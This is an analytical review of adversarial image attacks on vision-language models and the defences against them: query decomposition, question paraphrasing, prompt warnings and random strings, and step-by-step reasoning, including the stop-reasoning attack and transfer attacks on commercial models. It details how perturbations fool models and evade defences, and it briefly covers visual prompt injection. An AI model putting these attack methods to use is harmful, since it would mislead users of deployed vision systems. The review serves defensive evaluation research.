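The attack succeeds once the difference is above zero. Each step needs gradients for only two questions, whether the list has 20 candidates or 1,000. A longer list even helps the attacker, because with more classes to choose w from, one probably already scores close to the right answer. If the defender draws the list at random after receiving the picture, the attacker has to raise several wrong classes or lower the right one much further. But an organisation that sorts pictures into fixed categories would normally use the same list every time.

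The questions also share one image and, in LLaVA, one set of damaged features, so wrong answers tend to agree with each other, and several consistent answers may all come from the same mistake. Cui and colleagues' supplement gives an example in which a strong APGD attack on a photograph of two giraffes led LLaVA to describe a man and a dog pulling a cart. When asked separate questions, LLaVA counted no giraffes, identified the animals as dogs and placed them on a farm.

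An attacker can also change a model's confidence without changing its answer. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes PGD attacks on four models, including Gemma-3-12B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The attacks lowered confidence in correct answers and raised it in wrong ones, and the researchers kept only images whose answers did not change. They did not use the confidence scores to rank classes, but an attack could alter such a ranking in the same way without changing any written "yes" or "no".

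### The nearest test of an adapted attack

Nobody appears to have run the attack in the formula against query decomposition. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, came close with an attack called TokRA. It takes two photographs, say of a dog and a cat, and alters the dog picture until each visual token the language model receives resembles the token at the same position in the cat picture. TokRA uses no prompt, so the result doesn't depend on any particular question.

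The researchers tried this on 469 pairs of COCO pictures. In separate conversations, they asked the model what the main object was, whether there was a cat, and whether there was a dog. They counted a replacement as complete only if the model named the cat as the main object, said there was a cat and said there was no dog.

| Budget | Qwen3-VL confirms wrong object | Qwen3-VL complete replacement | Qwen2.5-VL confirms wrong object | Qwen2.5-VL complete replacement |
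|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% | 38.8% | 6.8% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% | 79.5% | 33.0% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% | 96.4% | 66.1% |

A model that answers "yes" for the cat and "no" for the dog would also rank the cat higher, so each complete replacement would defeat query decomposition if both animals were on the list. The true failure rate could be higher, because the attacker only needs the cat to score higher, even if the model also answers "yes" for the dog. With a budget of 4/255, Qwen3-VL confirmed the wrong object in another 42.4% of pictures but failed at least one of the other tests. In some of these, the wrong object may have scored higher. A stronger version of the attack than TokRA targeted only three of the four streams that carry visual information to Qwen3-VL's language model, and raised complete replacements at 4/255 to 50.1%.

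These results do not apply directly to Cui and colleagues' experiment. TokRA failed to converge within 500 steps on LLaVA-1.5, so Zhang and colleagues report no success rate for TokRA on that model. Their yes-or-no questions came without descriptions, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge the answers but did not check its judgements against people's. The attacker also needs the model's weights and has to deliver the picture without compression or resizing.

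Splitting did help against some attacks in the same experiments. Zhang and colleagues made an end-to-end PGD attack for a single prompt asking for the main object, with the wrong object's name as the target. Complete replacements stayed at about 24% at budgets from 4/255 to 16/255, largely because the model often still confirmed the original object when asked about it. An attack adapted from the encoder-only method PA-Attack had the opposite weakness. At 16/255, it made the model deny the original object in 31% of pictures but name the new one in fewer than 1%.

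An attack on a ranking works best if it both suppresses the right object and introduces a wrong one. Cui and colleagues' PGD attack pushed pictures away from the correct label without choosing a replacement, like the attack in the second row of the invented example. That may be partly why split questions did well against it.

### Sub-questions and voting

*PDA*, a 2026 defence, splits questions without a list of classes. A language model that never sees the picture writes five paraphrases of the question, each with three sub-questions. "Is this rice noodle soup?" might become questions about whether thin strands are visible, what texture they have and whether there is broth. The prompt for writing sub-questions recommends "long-necked animal" instead of "giraffe", so that a question does not supply the answer. The language model combines each set of three replies into one answer, and a majority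 vote among the five decides the final answer.

Against end-to-end PGD with a budget of 2/255, *PDA* raised the smaller LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on VQA V2 from 44.5% to 75.4%. On ImageNet-D, a set of synthetic pictures of objects in unusual settings, accuracy rose from 24.8% to 57.0%. The paper's ImageNet-D examples offer a choice of two objects. If all the questions have this format, the defended model did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

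Voting alone is unlikely to explain the gain on VQA V2. If five answers have independent errors and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. But if each is right 44.5% of the time, the majority is right only 40% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy. Voting could still help if the wrong answers differed from one another and the right one needed only the most votes, rather than a majority. The simpler explanation is that LLaVA answered the new questions much better than the original one, for which the attacker had made the perturbation.

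*PDA* tried to remove this advantage with adaptive attacks that averaged the loss over sampled paraphrases, sampled sub-questions or both. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 75% to 70–74% on VQA V2 and from 57% to 53–55% on ImageNet-D. These small drops would be good evidence for the defence if the attacks were strong, but there are reasons to doubt that they were.

- The attack that averaged over both paraphrases and sub-questions matched the real defence most closely, yet it left accuracy on VQA V2 at 74%, higher than either of the narrower attacks did. This suggests that its search for a perturbation worked badly.
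- The defence includes GPT-4.1-mini, whose gradients the attacker cannot compute. The paper does not explain how the attack dealt with this step.
- Ordinary PGD left the undefended model with 45% accuracy at 2/255 and 39% at 8/255. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), a sequence of stronger attacks reduced the same model's accuracy on VQA V2 from 74.5% to 2.9% at 2/255 and to zero at 4/255.

The clean scores in the two papers differ, so their test sets or scoring methods probably differ too, but that can hardly explain a gap between 45% and 2.9%. The defended accuracy of 70% to 75% is therefore an upper limit, and the true figure may be much lower.

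*PDA* also has simpler variants that help to isolate the effect of splitting. On ImageNet-D, the smaller LLaVA reached 57.0% accuracy with five reworded questions and a majority vote but no sub-questions, the same as with the full method. On VQA V2, the best variant without sub-questions reached 65.2%, about 10 points below the full method. Splitting may therefore help with varied questions about a scene but add little when the choice is already between a few named objects.

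Evidence from newer models is weaker. On pictures altered to fool LLaVA, *PDA* raised GPT-5's accuracy from 81% to 90% on VQA V2 and from 67% to 76% on ImageNet-D. Claude and Gemini gained between 5 and 10 points. The paper doesn't report these models' accuracy on unaltered pictures, so the extra questions might have raised it just as much there.

### Checking the picture instead of the answer

An extra question can help detect an attack even if its answer is useless. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *PIP*, asked InstructBLIP "Is there a clock?" about every picture, whatever the user wanted to know. They ignored the reply and recorded how strongly the model attended to each visual token as it began to answer. A simple classifier trained on 5,000 clean pictures and their attacked versions then detected 96.5% of end-to-end attacks with a budget of 8/255, with false alarms on about 1% of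 clean pictures. For encoder-only attacks, it detected every attacked picture but raised false alarms on 10% of clean ones. Asking three such questions and requiring two alarms reduced the false alarms to about 1%. With a budget of 2/255, the single question detected only about 40% of end-to-end attacks. The researchers did not test an attacker who tries to keep the attention pattern normal. A detector can't recover the right answer, so the system has to refuse or try another method.

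*VALD* (2026) also checks the model's own replies for consistency, as one part of a detector. Such checks work best when an attack makes the model contradict itself, for example by confirming both the dog and the cat. They would miss the giraffe photograph in which the wrong answers agreed with each other.

Another approach splits the picture instead of the question. Cropping changes the pixels that enter the encoder, which may disrupt a perturbation made for the whole image, whereas asking 20 questions about the whole image leaves the perturbation intact. But a crop can leave out something the answer depends on. *Defending LVLMs Against Vision Attacks Through Partial-Perception Supervision* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that majority votes over partial images made answers about clean pictures worse. Its method, DPS, instead puts the answers from partial images into the prompt as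 guidance and asks the model about the whole picture again. The paper reports that this reduced the average attack success rate by 76.3% across six datasets and three models.

A newer attack was much harder for DPS to stop. It still succeeded 52.94% of the time on COCO pictures and 71.84% on ImageNet pictures (*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, 2026).

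### What it costs, and what happens without a list

Query decomposition asks one question per candidate. Cui and colleagues needed 20 questions per picture in their test, and the full ImageNet list would need 1,000. They point out that a system can ask the questions in parallel, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation. Models like LLaVA can save some computation because the encoder only has to process the picture once and each question needs only the scores for the first token of the answer.

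*PDA* asks 15 questions about each picture and also calls a language model to write the questions and combine the answers. With the larger LLaVA on one graphics card, this took 15.5 seconds per ImageNet-D picture, against 4.5 seconds for a direct answer. The version with five reworded questions and no sub-questions took 5.5 seconds. Splitting therefore nearly tripled the larger model's time on this dataset, and it did not improve the smaller LLaVA's accuracy there.

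Query decomposition always chooses the class with the highest score, so it is certain to be wrong if the right class is missing from the list. A defender could reject pictures for which no candidate scores above a threshold, but an attacker who can raise a wrong class's confidence could get past that. Asking the model to propose candidates from the picture is no safer, since the attack may already have stopped it from recognising the right object.

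In *PDA*'s captioning experiment, the model first describes the attacked picture. A language model then writes questions to check the main object, the number of objects, their relation and the setting, and changes the caption only if the answers clearly contradict it. The researchers scored captions by their similarity to correct descriptions. The attack lowered the smaller LLaVA's score from 0.858 to 0.753, and the checks raised it to 0.774, recovering only a fifth of the loss.

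## Do longer, reworded or warning prompts help once the attacker knows them?

Adding a sentence to a prompt takes far less computation than asking 15 or 20 separate questions. In a 2024 experiment, one added sentence restored most of the quality of a model's captions for attacked pictures, but so did a string of random letters and digits. When the researchers remade the attacks with the new prompts in place, the captions lost about four fifths of that improvement, and answers to questions about pictures lost all of theirs.

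### Warnings, random text and rewritten questions

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models with Architecture and Prompt Design*, Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024) tested two models they call LLaVA 7B and LLaVA 13B. These combine a CLIP encoder with the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of the language model Vicuna. Both belong to Prismatic, a family of models that another group trained to compare designs, so their scores may differ from those of the original LLaVA-1.5.

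The researchers drew 1,000 examples at random for each task and ran end-to-end attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255. PGD and APGD took 100 steps each. FGSM took a single step and did much less damage.

They scored captions of COCO photographs with CIDEr, which counts the short word sequences that a model's caption shares with captions people wrote for the same picture. Rare sequences count for more, so matching "giraffe" raises the score more than matching "a man". Scores can exceed 100 because CIDEr is not a percentage.

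The original prompt was "Provide a short caption for this image." The researchers tried putting each of four texts in front of it:

- a warning: "Given image could be adversarially perturbed."
- a statement: "Consider the given image being adversarially perturbed."
- a random sentence: "Clouds drift quietly over the ancient, forgotten city."
- a random string of 50 letters and digits, beginning "ryFo8ZVcyN".

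For VQA V2, the language model Mistral 7B rewrote each question. One instruction asked it to rephrase the question without changing the answer, and another asked for a longer question with the same answer. Two more also asked for a longer question, but one told Mistral that the picture could be adversarially perturbed and the other that it would be. The paper does not describe passing these warnings on to LLaVA, so the VQA V2 results are about reworded questions. Only the caption experiment clearly tests a warning given to the model that sees the picture.

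### Random text works as well as a warning

At first, the attacker made every perturbation with the original prompt, and the researchers then changed the prompt. The table gives the CIDEr scores.

| Text before the request | 7B clean | 7B APGD | 13B clean | 13B APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original prompt) | 119.02 | 12.54 | 123.71 | 6.98 |
| Warning | 112.78 | 91.46 | 125.28 | 113.54 |
| Statement | 64.11 | 54.05 | 122.10 | 114.65 |
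| Random sentence | 108.00 | 88.45 | 120.72 | 111.13 |
| Random string | 120.90 | 94.61 | 120.49 | 111.69 |

The six-word warning raised the 7B model's score under attack from 12.54 to 91.46, but there is no sign that its meaning helped. The random string, a control that changes the prompt without mentioning tampering, scored 3 points higher than the warning on the 7B model and 2 points lower on the 13B model.

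A warning's meaning may even do harm. Telling the 7B model that the picture was perturbed cut its score on clean pictures from 119.02 to 64.11, though the 13B model lost almost nothing. The attack then lowered the 7B model's score by only another 16%, the smallest relative drop of the five prompts, but only because the captions were already poor. Bhagwatkar and colleagues concluded that a small model would need a reliable detector, so that it received the warning only with attacked pictures.

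Rewriting the questions also helped on VQA V2, though less dramatically.

| Question | 7B clean | 7B APGD | 13B clean | 13B APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.00% | 26.73% | 75.39% | 33.56% |
| Rephrased | 68.30% | 48.84% | 71.02% | 54.77% |
| Lengthened | 57.14% | 42.24% | 58.59% | 45.93% |
| Rewritten after a warning to Mistral | 69.78% | 49.95% | 71.79% | 63.20% |
| Rewritten after a statement to Mistral | 69.99% | 50.68% | 72.00% | 55.56% |

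Length does not seem to protect the model. With the 7B model, lengthened and rephrased questions were about equally robust in proportion, as the attack removed 26% and 28% of their clean accuracy. But lengthening the questions lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 13 points, while rephrasing them lowered it by less than 2. The two instructions that mentioned perturbation also asked for longer questions, yet they barely lowered the 7B model's accuracy on clean pictures. The reason is unclear because the paper does not include the rewritten questions, but Mistral may have changed the questions less in those two cases.

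Rephrasing the questions raised the 7B model's accuracy to only 48.84%, about 5 points above the score of the network trained without pictures. Rephrasing may have stopped the attack from pushing the model away from the right answer while restoring little of the visual information. Accuracy with rephrased questions was higher under PGD, at 58.03%.

### Closer attention or a poor fit?

Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that a model attends more closely to its inputs when it is hard to tell how they are related. A sentence about clouds over a forgotten city, followed by a request to caption a photograph of a dog, might have this effect. They did not measure attention, and the idea does not explain why rephrasing the question raised the 7B model's accuracy by 22 points, since a rephrased question is as clearly related to the picture as the original.

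The other explanation is that the new prompts differed from the one used to create the attack. APGD optimised the perturbation for the seven words of the original request, so adding text may make the perturbation less effective. This would explain why almost any new text helped, whatever it meant.

On the 13B model, APGD did more damage than PGD with the original prompt, leaving a CIDEr score of 6.98 against 14.60, but less damage with each of the four added texts. With the statement added, for instance, the score was 114.65 under APGD and 106.40 under PGD. These results also hint that an attack fitted more closely to the original prompt loses more of its power when the prompt changes. On the 7B model, however, APGD remained the stronger attack under every prompt.

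Stronger support comes from attacks that never used the user's question. *PDA*, the 2026 defence that paraphrases and splits questions, recovered about three quarters of the VQA V2 accuracy that LLaVA lost to end-to-end PGD. Against three such attacks, all black-box, it recovered less than half of the loss. The comparison is rough because the black-box attacks did much less damage to begin with, but a mismatch between the attacker's prompt and the defended prompt would produce this difference.

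A perturbation can also change a model's answers to some questions while leaving its answers to others nearly unchanged. Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Answer It or Not?*, altered 200 photographs so that the model BLIP-2 would answer "unknown" to questions about private details, such as the name on a driving licence, but still answer general questions. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, BLIP-2 answered "unknown" to 93.0% of the private questions, and 92.4% of its answers to general questions stayed very close to its original answers.

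Part of this separation occurs even when the attack isn't designed to produce it. When Bai and colleagues ran an older method on the private questions alone, with nothing in the calculation to protect other answers, 82.0% of the general answers stayed nearly the same. With a method designed to carry over between prompts, only 55.3% did.

These results also show the limits of rewording. Bai and colleagues used only a fifth of the private questions to make their images, and the images also worked on most of the others. A user who rephrased a private question would probably still get "unknown". Rewording may defeat an image fitted to one prompt, but it is a weaker defence against an image fitted to many questions on the same subject.

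*PDA* also tested two older defences that make small changes to the prompt and combine the answers to ten versions of it. The results are harder to reconcile with the large gains from random text. Inserting random characters raised LLaVA's accuracy on attacked VQA V2 pictures only from 44.5% to 44.9%, and paraphrasing raised it to 45.2%. Random insertions did not improve captions.

According to the paper, this is because small edits and synonyms barely change what the prompt means to the model. Its larger rewordings, such as replacing a choice between "jeans" and "t shirt" with one between "leg area" and "chest area", did better. Taking a majority vote across five of them raised accuracy on VQA V2 from 47.2% to 58.4%. The size of the change may therefore matter, and putting a 50-character string in front of a seven-word request is a large change. But ordinary rephrasing gained 22 points in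 one study and less than 1 in the other, perhaps partly because the attacks differed.

### When the attacker uses the new prompt

Rerunning the attack with the new prompt shows whether the prompt makes the model more robust or only helps because the old attack was made for a different prompt. An early version of the study, *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (July 2024), did not include this test and recommended prompt changes as a defence for deployed models that needs few resources. The version published that November added the test. The next table compares CIDEr scores under APGD when the researchers reused the old attack and when they remade it for each prompt.

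| Text before the request | 7B, old attack | 7B, remade attack | 13B, old attack | 13B, remade attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original prompt) | 12.54 | 12.54 | 6.98 | 6.98 |
| Warning | 91.46 | 26.56 | 113.54 | 31.21 |
| Statement | 54.05 | 14.60 | 114.65 | 30.13 |
| Random string | 94.61 | 28.18 | 111.69 | 30.28 |

For the 7B model, the warning's gain over the original prompt shrank from 79 points to 14 once the attacker knew the prompts, and the random string's gain shrank from 82 to 16. Most of the apparent protection had come from the attacker using the wrong prompt. The random string still did about as well as the warning, so the warning's meaning doesn't explain the remaining gain either.

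On VQA V2, neither prompt helped once the attacker knew it. The 7B model's accuracy was 26.08% with the warning version and 24.96% with the statement version, compared with 26.73% for the original questions. The 13B model scored 30.37% and 29.77%, which is 3 to 4 points below the 33.56% baseline given in the paper's other tables. The paper appears to show small gains for the 13B model here only because it repeats the 7B model's 26.73% as the baseline by mistake.

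Bhagwatkar and colleagues did not rerun the attack for the random sentence or the plain rephrased and lengthened questions, but they say an attacker could easily break rephrasing. The VQA V2 retest appears to have used the same questions from Mistral. If it did, it also tested rewording, and the rewording failed.

### Is the remaining gain on captions real?

The new prompts kept an advantage of 14 to 24 points on captions, except for the statement on the 7B model, which kept only 2. The extra text may make the model slightly harder to fool, or APGD may have been worse at finding a harmful image for the longer prompts.

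The attack searches in this study sometimes did worse with a larger budget, a clear sign that they missed the most damaging images. Any image allowed by a budget of 8/255 is also allowed by one of 16/255, so a perfect search would never do worse with 16/255. On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, APGD reduced the 7B model's accuracy to 9.31% with a budget of 8/255 but only to 27.54% with 16/255. On COCO captions, the CIDEr score under PGD was 18.54 with a budget of 4/255 and 22.84 with 8/255. Some of the paper's supplementary tables repeat numbers between the two models, so copying errors may explain some of these results.

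Another group's attack was much more effective within a smaller budget. *Robust CLIP* reports that its sequence of attacks reduced LLaVA-1.5 7B's CIDEr score on COCO from 115.5 to 3.1 with a budget of 4/255. With the same budget, Bhagwatkar and colleagues' APGD left their 7B model at 30.20. The *Robust CLIP* attack, like Malik and colleagues', retried the images that had survived earlier rounds. The two models are not identical, but the 27-point gap between the attacks is larger than any advantage the new prompts kept.

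Weak optimisation could therefore explain all of the remaining advantage, although nobody appears to have shown that it does. All three prompts kept some advantage under APGD with both models, which is evidence against this explanation. A stronger test would give every prompt the same sequence of attacks, with more steps and several starting points, such as the image that already fools the model under the original prompt.

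Even if the gain from the warning is real, it would make little practical difference. With the warning in its prompt, a 7B model's score still falls by 76%, from 112.78 on clean pictures to 26.56 on attacked ones.

### Can the defender keep the text secret?

The remade attacks model an attacker who knows the prompt's exact wording. That assumption is reasonable for a fixed warning in a public product, but a developer could start every request with a new random string that the attacker could not know in advance. Adding the string does not seem to reduce performance on clean pictures.

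An attacker can respond by computing the perturbation over many random strings at once, much as Athalye and colleagues averaged over random changes to a picture. No published study appears to have tried this against random strings, so it is unknown whether the defence would work. It may well fail, since attackers can already make images that work under many different prompts. The adaptive attacks in *PDA* averaged over paraphrases and barely lowered its accuracy, but they were probably too weak for the result to be conclusive.

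Attackers may also lack the model's weights. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried an attack called ZOO, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs alone. It had no visible effect on the 7B model after 1,000 steps. Other attackers prepare the image on public models instead, and then the secrecy of the prompt hardly matters.

### Current models

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary PGD on a group of public CLIP models to alter pictures until their features resembled those of something else. The altered pictures fooled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2, among others. In hundreds of attempts to make models misidentify people or accept forbidden pictures, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

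Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, also computed their perturbations on public models. They used an open model's replies to find the parts of a picture where changes would matter most. Their images succeeded up to 93% of the time against GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though they never queried those models while preparing the images.

Neither attack tailors the perturbation to the words a user later types. Adding a random string or rephrasing the question therefore cannot help by disrupting a match between image and prompt, the effect that probably produced most of the gains on LLaVA. New text could still help in another way, such as by drawing the model's attention to undamaged parts of the picture, but neither paper tests this.

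Warnings may be more useful against visual prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an image for the model to follow. Here a warning can give the model a rule to apply, such as ignoring any commands in the image. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested a system prompt that included such a rule and told the model to use only tools related to the user's request. The prompt reduced the attack's success rate on Gemini 3.1 Pro from 85% to 18%, but the rate on GPT-5.5 barely changed, at 46%.

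Shrinking the picture and enlarging it again had nearly the opposite effect, cutting the attack's success rate to 4% on GPT-5.5 but leaving it at 57% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer would therefore have to test each defence on the model in use. The 18% for Gemini would be strong evidence for the system prompt if the attacker had prepared the images with that prompt in place, and much weaker evidence otherwise.

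The rule in such a prompt has no obvious counterpart for the attacks that Zhang and colleagues describe, because their images contain no commands to ignore. The model's answer matches its reading of the image, but that reading is wrong. A warning that someone may have altered the image gives the model no information about what the original showed.

In one of their examples, a warning might even help the attacker. A user asks whether a news photograph shows a real or a fabricated event, and the perturbation makes the model reply that the image appears altered or synthetic. The attacker did alter the pixels, but the event was real. A standing instruction to suspect tampering might make that reply more likely. No published study appears to have measured this risk or run an adaptive attack against a general tampering warning on a current model.

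## Does asking the model to reason step by step make it harder to fool?

A model that reasons before answering writes a rationale, so its answer depends on that text as well as on the image. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLMs with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Images*, found that reasoning first gave three open models some protection even when the attacker knew the prompt. Rewording the question had not protected models against such an attacker on VQA V2. But most of the protection from reasoning disappeared once the attacker made the models skip it.

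### Three attacks on a model that reasons

Wang and colleagues tested MiniGPT4-7B, OpenFlamingo-9B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, all from 2023. LLaVA could not reason step by step at first, so they fine-tuned it to do so. The multiple-choice questions came from ScienceQA and A-OKVQA. A-OKVQA questions are about everyday photographs, require common sense or general knowledge, and always have four options.

The end-to-end attacks used the same prompt as the user and ran up to 200 steps of PGD with a budget of 16/255. The prompt required the model to give its choice in a fixed form, such as "The answer is (A)." Wang and colleagues counted a letter as an answer only if it appeared in that sentence.

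The answer attack ignores the rationale. The attacker maximises

L_answer = −log P(correct letter),

the usual loss for an untargeted attack. It works equally well on a model that answers directly, so it allows a comparison with and without reasoning.

In the rationale attack, the attacker tries to change the reasoning as well, and maximises

KL(attacked rationale, clean rationale) + L_answer.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose that at one position in the rationale the model gives "snow" a probability of 90% and "sand" 10% with the clean picture, and 50% each with the attacked one. That position contributes 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. The same shift between "big" and "large" would contribute just as much, although it could hardly change the answer.

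The stop-reasoning attack targets the decision to reason at all. The attacker maximises

−CE(start of the reply, answer template) + L_answer.

The cross-entropy (CE) is small when the model gives a high probability to the words of the template, "The answer is." The first term therefore rewards a picture that makes the model begin with its answer, and the second rewards one that makes it choose a wrong letter. If the attack works, the model answers directly despite the instruction to reason.

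The table gives the accuracy that remained after each attack. "Direct" means that the prompt did not ask for reasoning.

| Model and dataset | Direct, answer attack | Reasoning, answer attack | Reasoning, rationale attack | Reasoning, stop-reasoning attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT4, A-OKVQA | 0.76% | 16.06% | 29.06% | 2.87% |
| MiniGPT4, ScienceQA | 1.17% | 31.51% | 44.40% | 11.20% |
| OpenFlamingo, A-OKVQA | 3.52% | 11.14% | 10.79% | 4.95% |
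| OpenFlamingo, ScienceQA | 3.66% | 34.73% | 28.87% | 20.04% |
| LLaVA, A-OKVQA | 0.74% | 36.22% | 21.88% | 12.02% |

Reasoning raised accuracy under the answer attack in every row, by 8 to 35 percentage points. But on A-OKVQA, only LLaVA scored above the 25% expected from picking one of the four options at random. Under the stop-reasoning attack, all three models scored well below 25%.

### What the rationale contributes

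Most of the successful answer attacks also changed the rationale, although the loss did not reward this. Wang and colleagues concluded that an attacker usually has to alter both the rationale and the answer, which is harder than altering a single letter. One reply in their paper shows how a rationale could make an answer harder to change. The model writes that there are no signs of sun or snow, rules out two options on that basis, and chooses hail. If the attacker leaves that sentence intact, choosing snow would contradict it.

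The researchers examined 100 A-OKVQA cases per model under the rationale attack and sorted the changes to the rationale by hand as key or trivial, to find out which ones matter. A key change altered words needed to work out the right answer, while a trivial change left that information in place. Most successful attacks involved key changes. The model tended to keep its correct answer when the rationale stayed the same or changed only trivially.

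On MiniGPT4, the rationale attack was weaker than the plain answer attack, leaving 29.06% accuracy on A-OKVQA instead of 16.06%. A partial explanation is that the KL term rewards any change of wording, so PGD can use much of the budget on words that don't affect the answer. The attackers also refreshed the reference rationale every ten steps using the latest attacked picture, so they may have been pushing the text away from a version that was already wrong. On LLaVA, adding the KL term strengthened the attack, and accuracy fell from 36.22% to 21.88%.

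The counts show that wrong rationales and wrong answers occur together, but not that a sound rationale protects the answer. The model produces both from the same damaged features, so a badly damaged picture could spoil each separately. A better test would be to give the model an attacked picture together with the rationale it wrote for the clean one. A correct answer would show that the rationale protects the answer, while a wrong one would mean that a sound rationale is mostly a sign that the attack failed.

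Wang and colleagues' ImageNet test suggests that the protection from step-by-step reasoning depends on the question giving the model something to reason about. They built multiple-choice questions from 4, 8 or 16 ImageNet classes and asked "What is the class of the image?" The options in the four-class version were an English setter, a Persian cat, a school bus and a pineapple, which are easy to tell apart. Under the answer attack, accuracy was 0.00% without reasoning and 4.19% with it.

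When the task is just to recognise the object, a rationale can do little more than describe what the model has already misperceived. In one example, the model took a panda for a bison and explained that it was looking at "a black and white photograph of a bison", attributing the panda's colouring to the photograph. In another, it took a bison for a chow, a breed of dog, and its rationale mentioned a collar where the picture showed a horn. Wang and colleagues value such rationales because they help a researcher understand the error. But the rationales could harm ordinary users, because a detailed description makes a wrong answer more convincing.

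### Were the attacks on reasoning as strong?

Reasoning also makes the attacker's calculation harder, which could account for part of the gain. To see how a model responds to an altered picture, the attacker must let it write the whole reply, one token at a time. Wang and colleagues found this too slow to repeat at each of the attack's 200 steps. Instead, they fed the model an earlier reply as fixed text, calculated in a single pass how the picture affected the probabilities of the words in that reply, and had the model write a new reply only every ten steps.

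The gradient therefore shows how to change the answer, assuming the model writes the same rationale again. But the altered image may lead the model to write a different rationale, which may lead back to the right answer. A direct answer has almost no text before it, so this problem hardly arises.

The stopping rule probably widened the difference. The attack stopped as soon as the quick calculation gave a wrong answer, and the model wrote its real reply only after that. If that reply was correct, the attack counted as a failure, even if most of the 200 steps were unused. A more persistent attacker would have checked the real reply and continued if it was correct.

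The results for a smaller budget confirm that the search missed some harmful pictures. When MiniGPT4 reasoned on ScienceQA, the answer attack reduced its accuracy to 25.55% with a budget of 8/255, but only to 31.51% with 16/255. A perfect search with the larger budget would have reduced it to 25.55% or lower. When the model answered directly, Wang and colleagues found that the larger budget did reduce accuracy further, to 1.17% compared with 3.12% for the smaller one.

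Step-by-step reasoning may protect a model partly by making the gradient less useful to an attacker, as did the classifier defences that Athalye and colleagues broke. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the protection comes from this effect. Measuring it would require a search for adversarial images that lets the model rewrite its rationale at every step.

### Does stopping the reasoning remove the gain?

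In Wang and colleagues' results, the stop-reasoning attack greatly reduces the extra robustness from reasoning but does not eliminate it, although they write in their conclusion that it does. LLaVA kept 22.39% accuracy on ScienceQA under this attack, compared with 1.13% when it replied directly under the answer attack. Taking the gain from reasoning as the difference between the first two columns of the table, the stop-reasoning attack removed 86% of it for MiniGPT4 on A-OKVQA, but only 47% for OpenFlamingo on ScienceQA and between 67% and 81% in the other three rows.

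They suggest two reasons why some of the gain survived. First, the prompt that asks for reasoning differs from the one that asks for a direct answer, so the comparison isn't exact even when the attack stops the reasoning. Second, the attack doesn't always stop the reasoning. On A-OKVQA, MiniGPT4 still reasoned in 5.35% of cases, which is enough to explain why its accuracy was 2 points higher than when it was asked for a direct answer.

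The larger gaps on ScienceQA need a different explanation, unless the attack failed to stop the reasoning much more often there. The attacker has to stop the reasoning and change the answer with the same pixels, and PGD may not have had enough steps to do both. If an image does make the model answer immediately, that answer should probably not be much more robust than one given to a prompt that asks for it directly. A longer search might therefore close most of the gap, though this is a prediction.

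The choice of test questions complicates all these comparisons. Wang and colleagues attacked only questions that a model had answered correctly while reasoning, because the other attacks require a correct rationale. Accuracy with reasoning was therefore 100% before any attack. When the models answered the same questions directly, also before any attack, MiniGPT4 scored 61.38% on A-OKVQA and 66.28% on ScienceQA, and OpenFlamingo scored about 35% on both.

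These starting points do not show that reasoning makes the models more accurate. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with reasoning and 60 without, and 40 of these are the same questions. The two methods are equally accurate. But if an experimenter keeps only the 60 questions the model answered correctly with reasoning, direct answering starts at 40 out of 60, or 67%, because the test excludes the 20 questions the model answered correctly only without reasoning.

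One way to allow for this is to compare the share of initially correct answers that survived. The adjustment makes little difference for MiniGPT4, which kept between 1% and 2% of its correct answers when answering directly, against 16.06% and 31.51% with reasoning. For OpenFlamingo on A-OKVQA, it removes nearly the whole effect, since the model kept about 10% of its correct answers (3.52 points out of 34.80) when answering directly and 11.14% with reasoning. On ScienceQA, OpenFlamingo still did much better with reasoning, keeping 34.73% compared with about 11%.

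Even the adjusted figures compare different sets of questions, since the questions a model answers correctly under both prompts may be easier. A cleaner experiment would attack every question under both prompts and report accuracy over the whole set, which is the accuracy a user would experience.

The scoring may make the stop-reasoning attack look stronger than it is in practice, because an attack counted as successful whenever the model failed to pick the right option, even if it picked none. In two of the ten cases in the paper's appendix, the model stopped under this attack before giving any answer. The template has nothing between its brackets, so the loss may encourage stopping without an answer. A blank reply is still a failure, but a user would notice it at once, and a program could detect it and ask again.

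### Rejecting answers that come without reasoning

The stop-reasoning attack is easy to detect, because the developer asked for a rationale and the reply has none. A program could reject every reply that lacks one. On A-OKVQA, the attack stopped MiniGPT4 from reasoning in about 95% of cases, so this check would have flagged nearly all of the attacked pictures.

Wang and colleagues object that treating a reply without reasoning as a sign of attack would produce many false alarms, because a model may also skip the reasoning when a clean picture is too simple to need it. They make this point in a single sentence and give no false-alarm rate. The rate surely depends on the model and the prompt, and a developer could measure it by asking for reasoning about a few thousand clean pictures and counting the replies that contain none.

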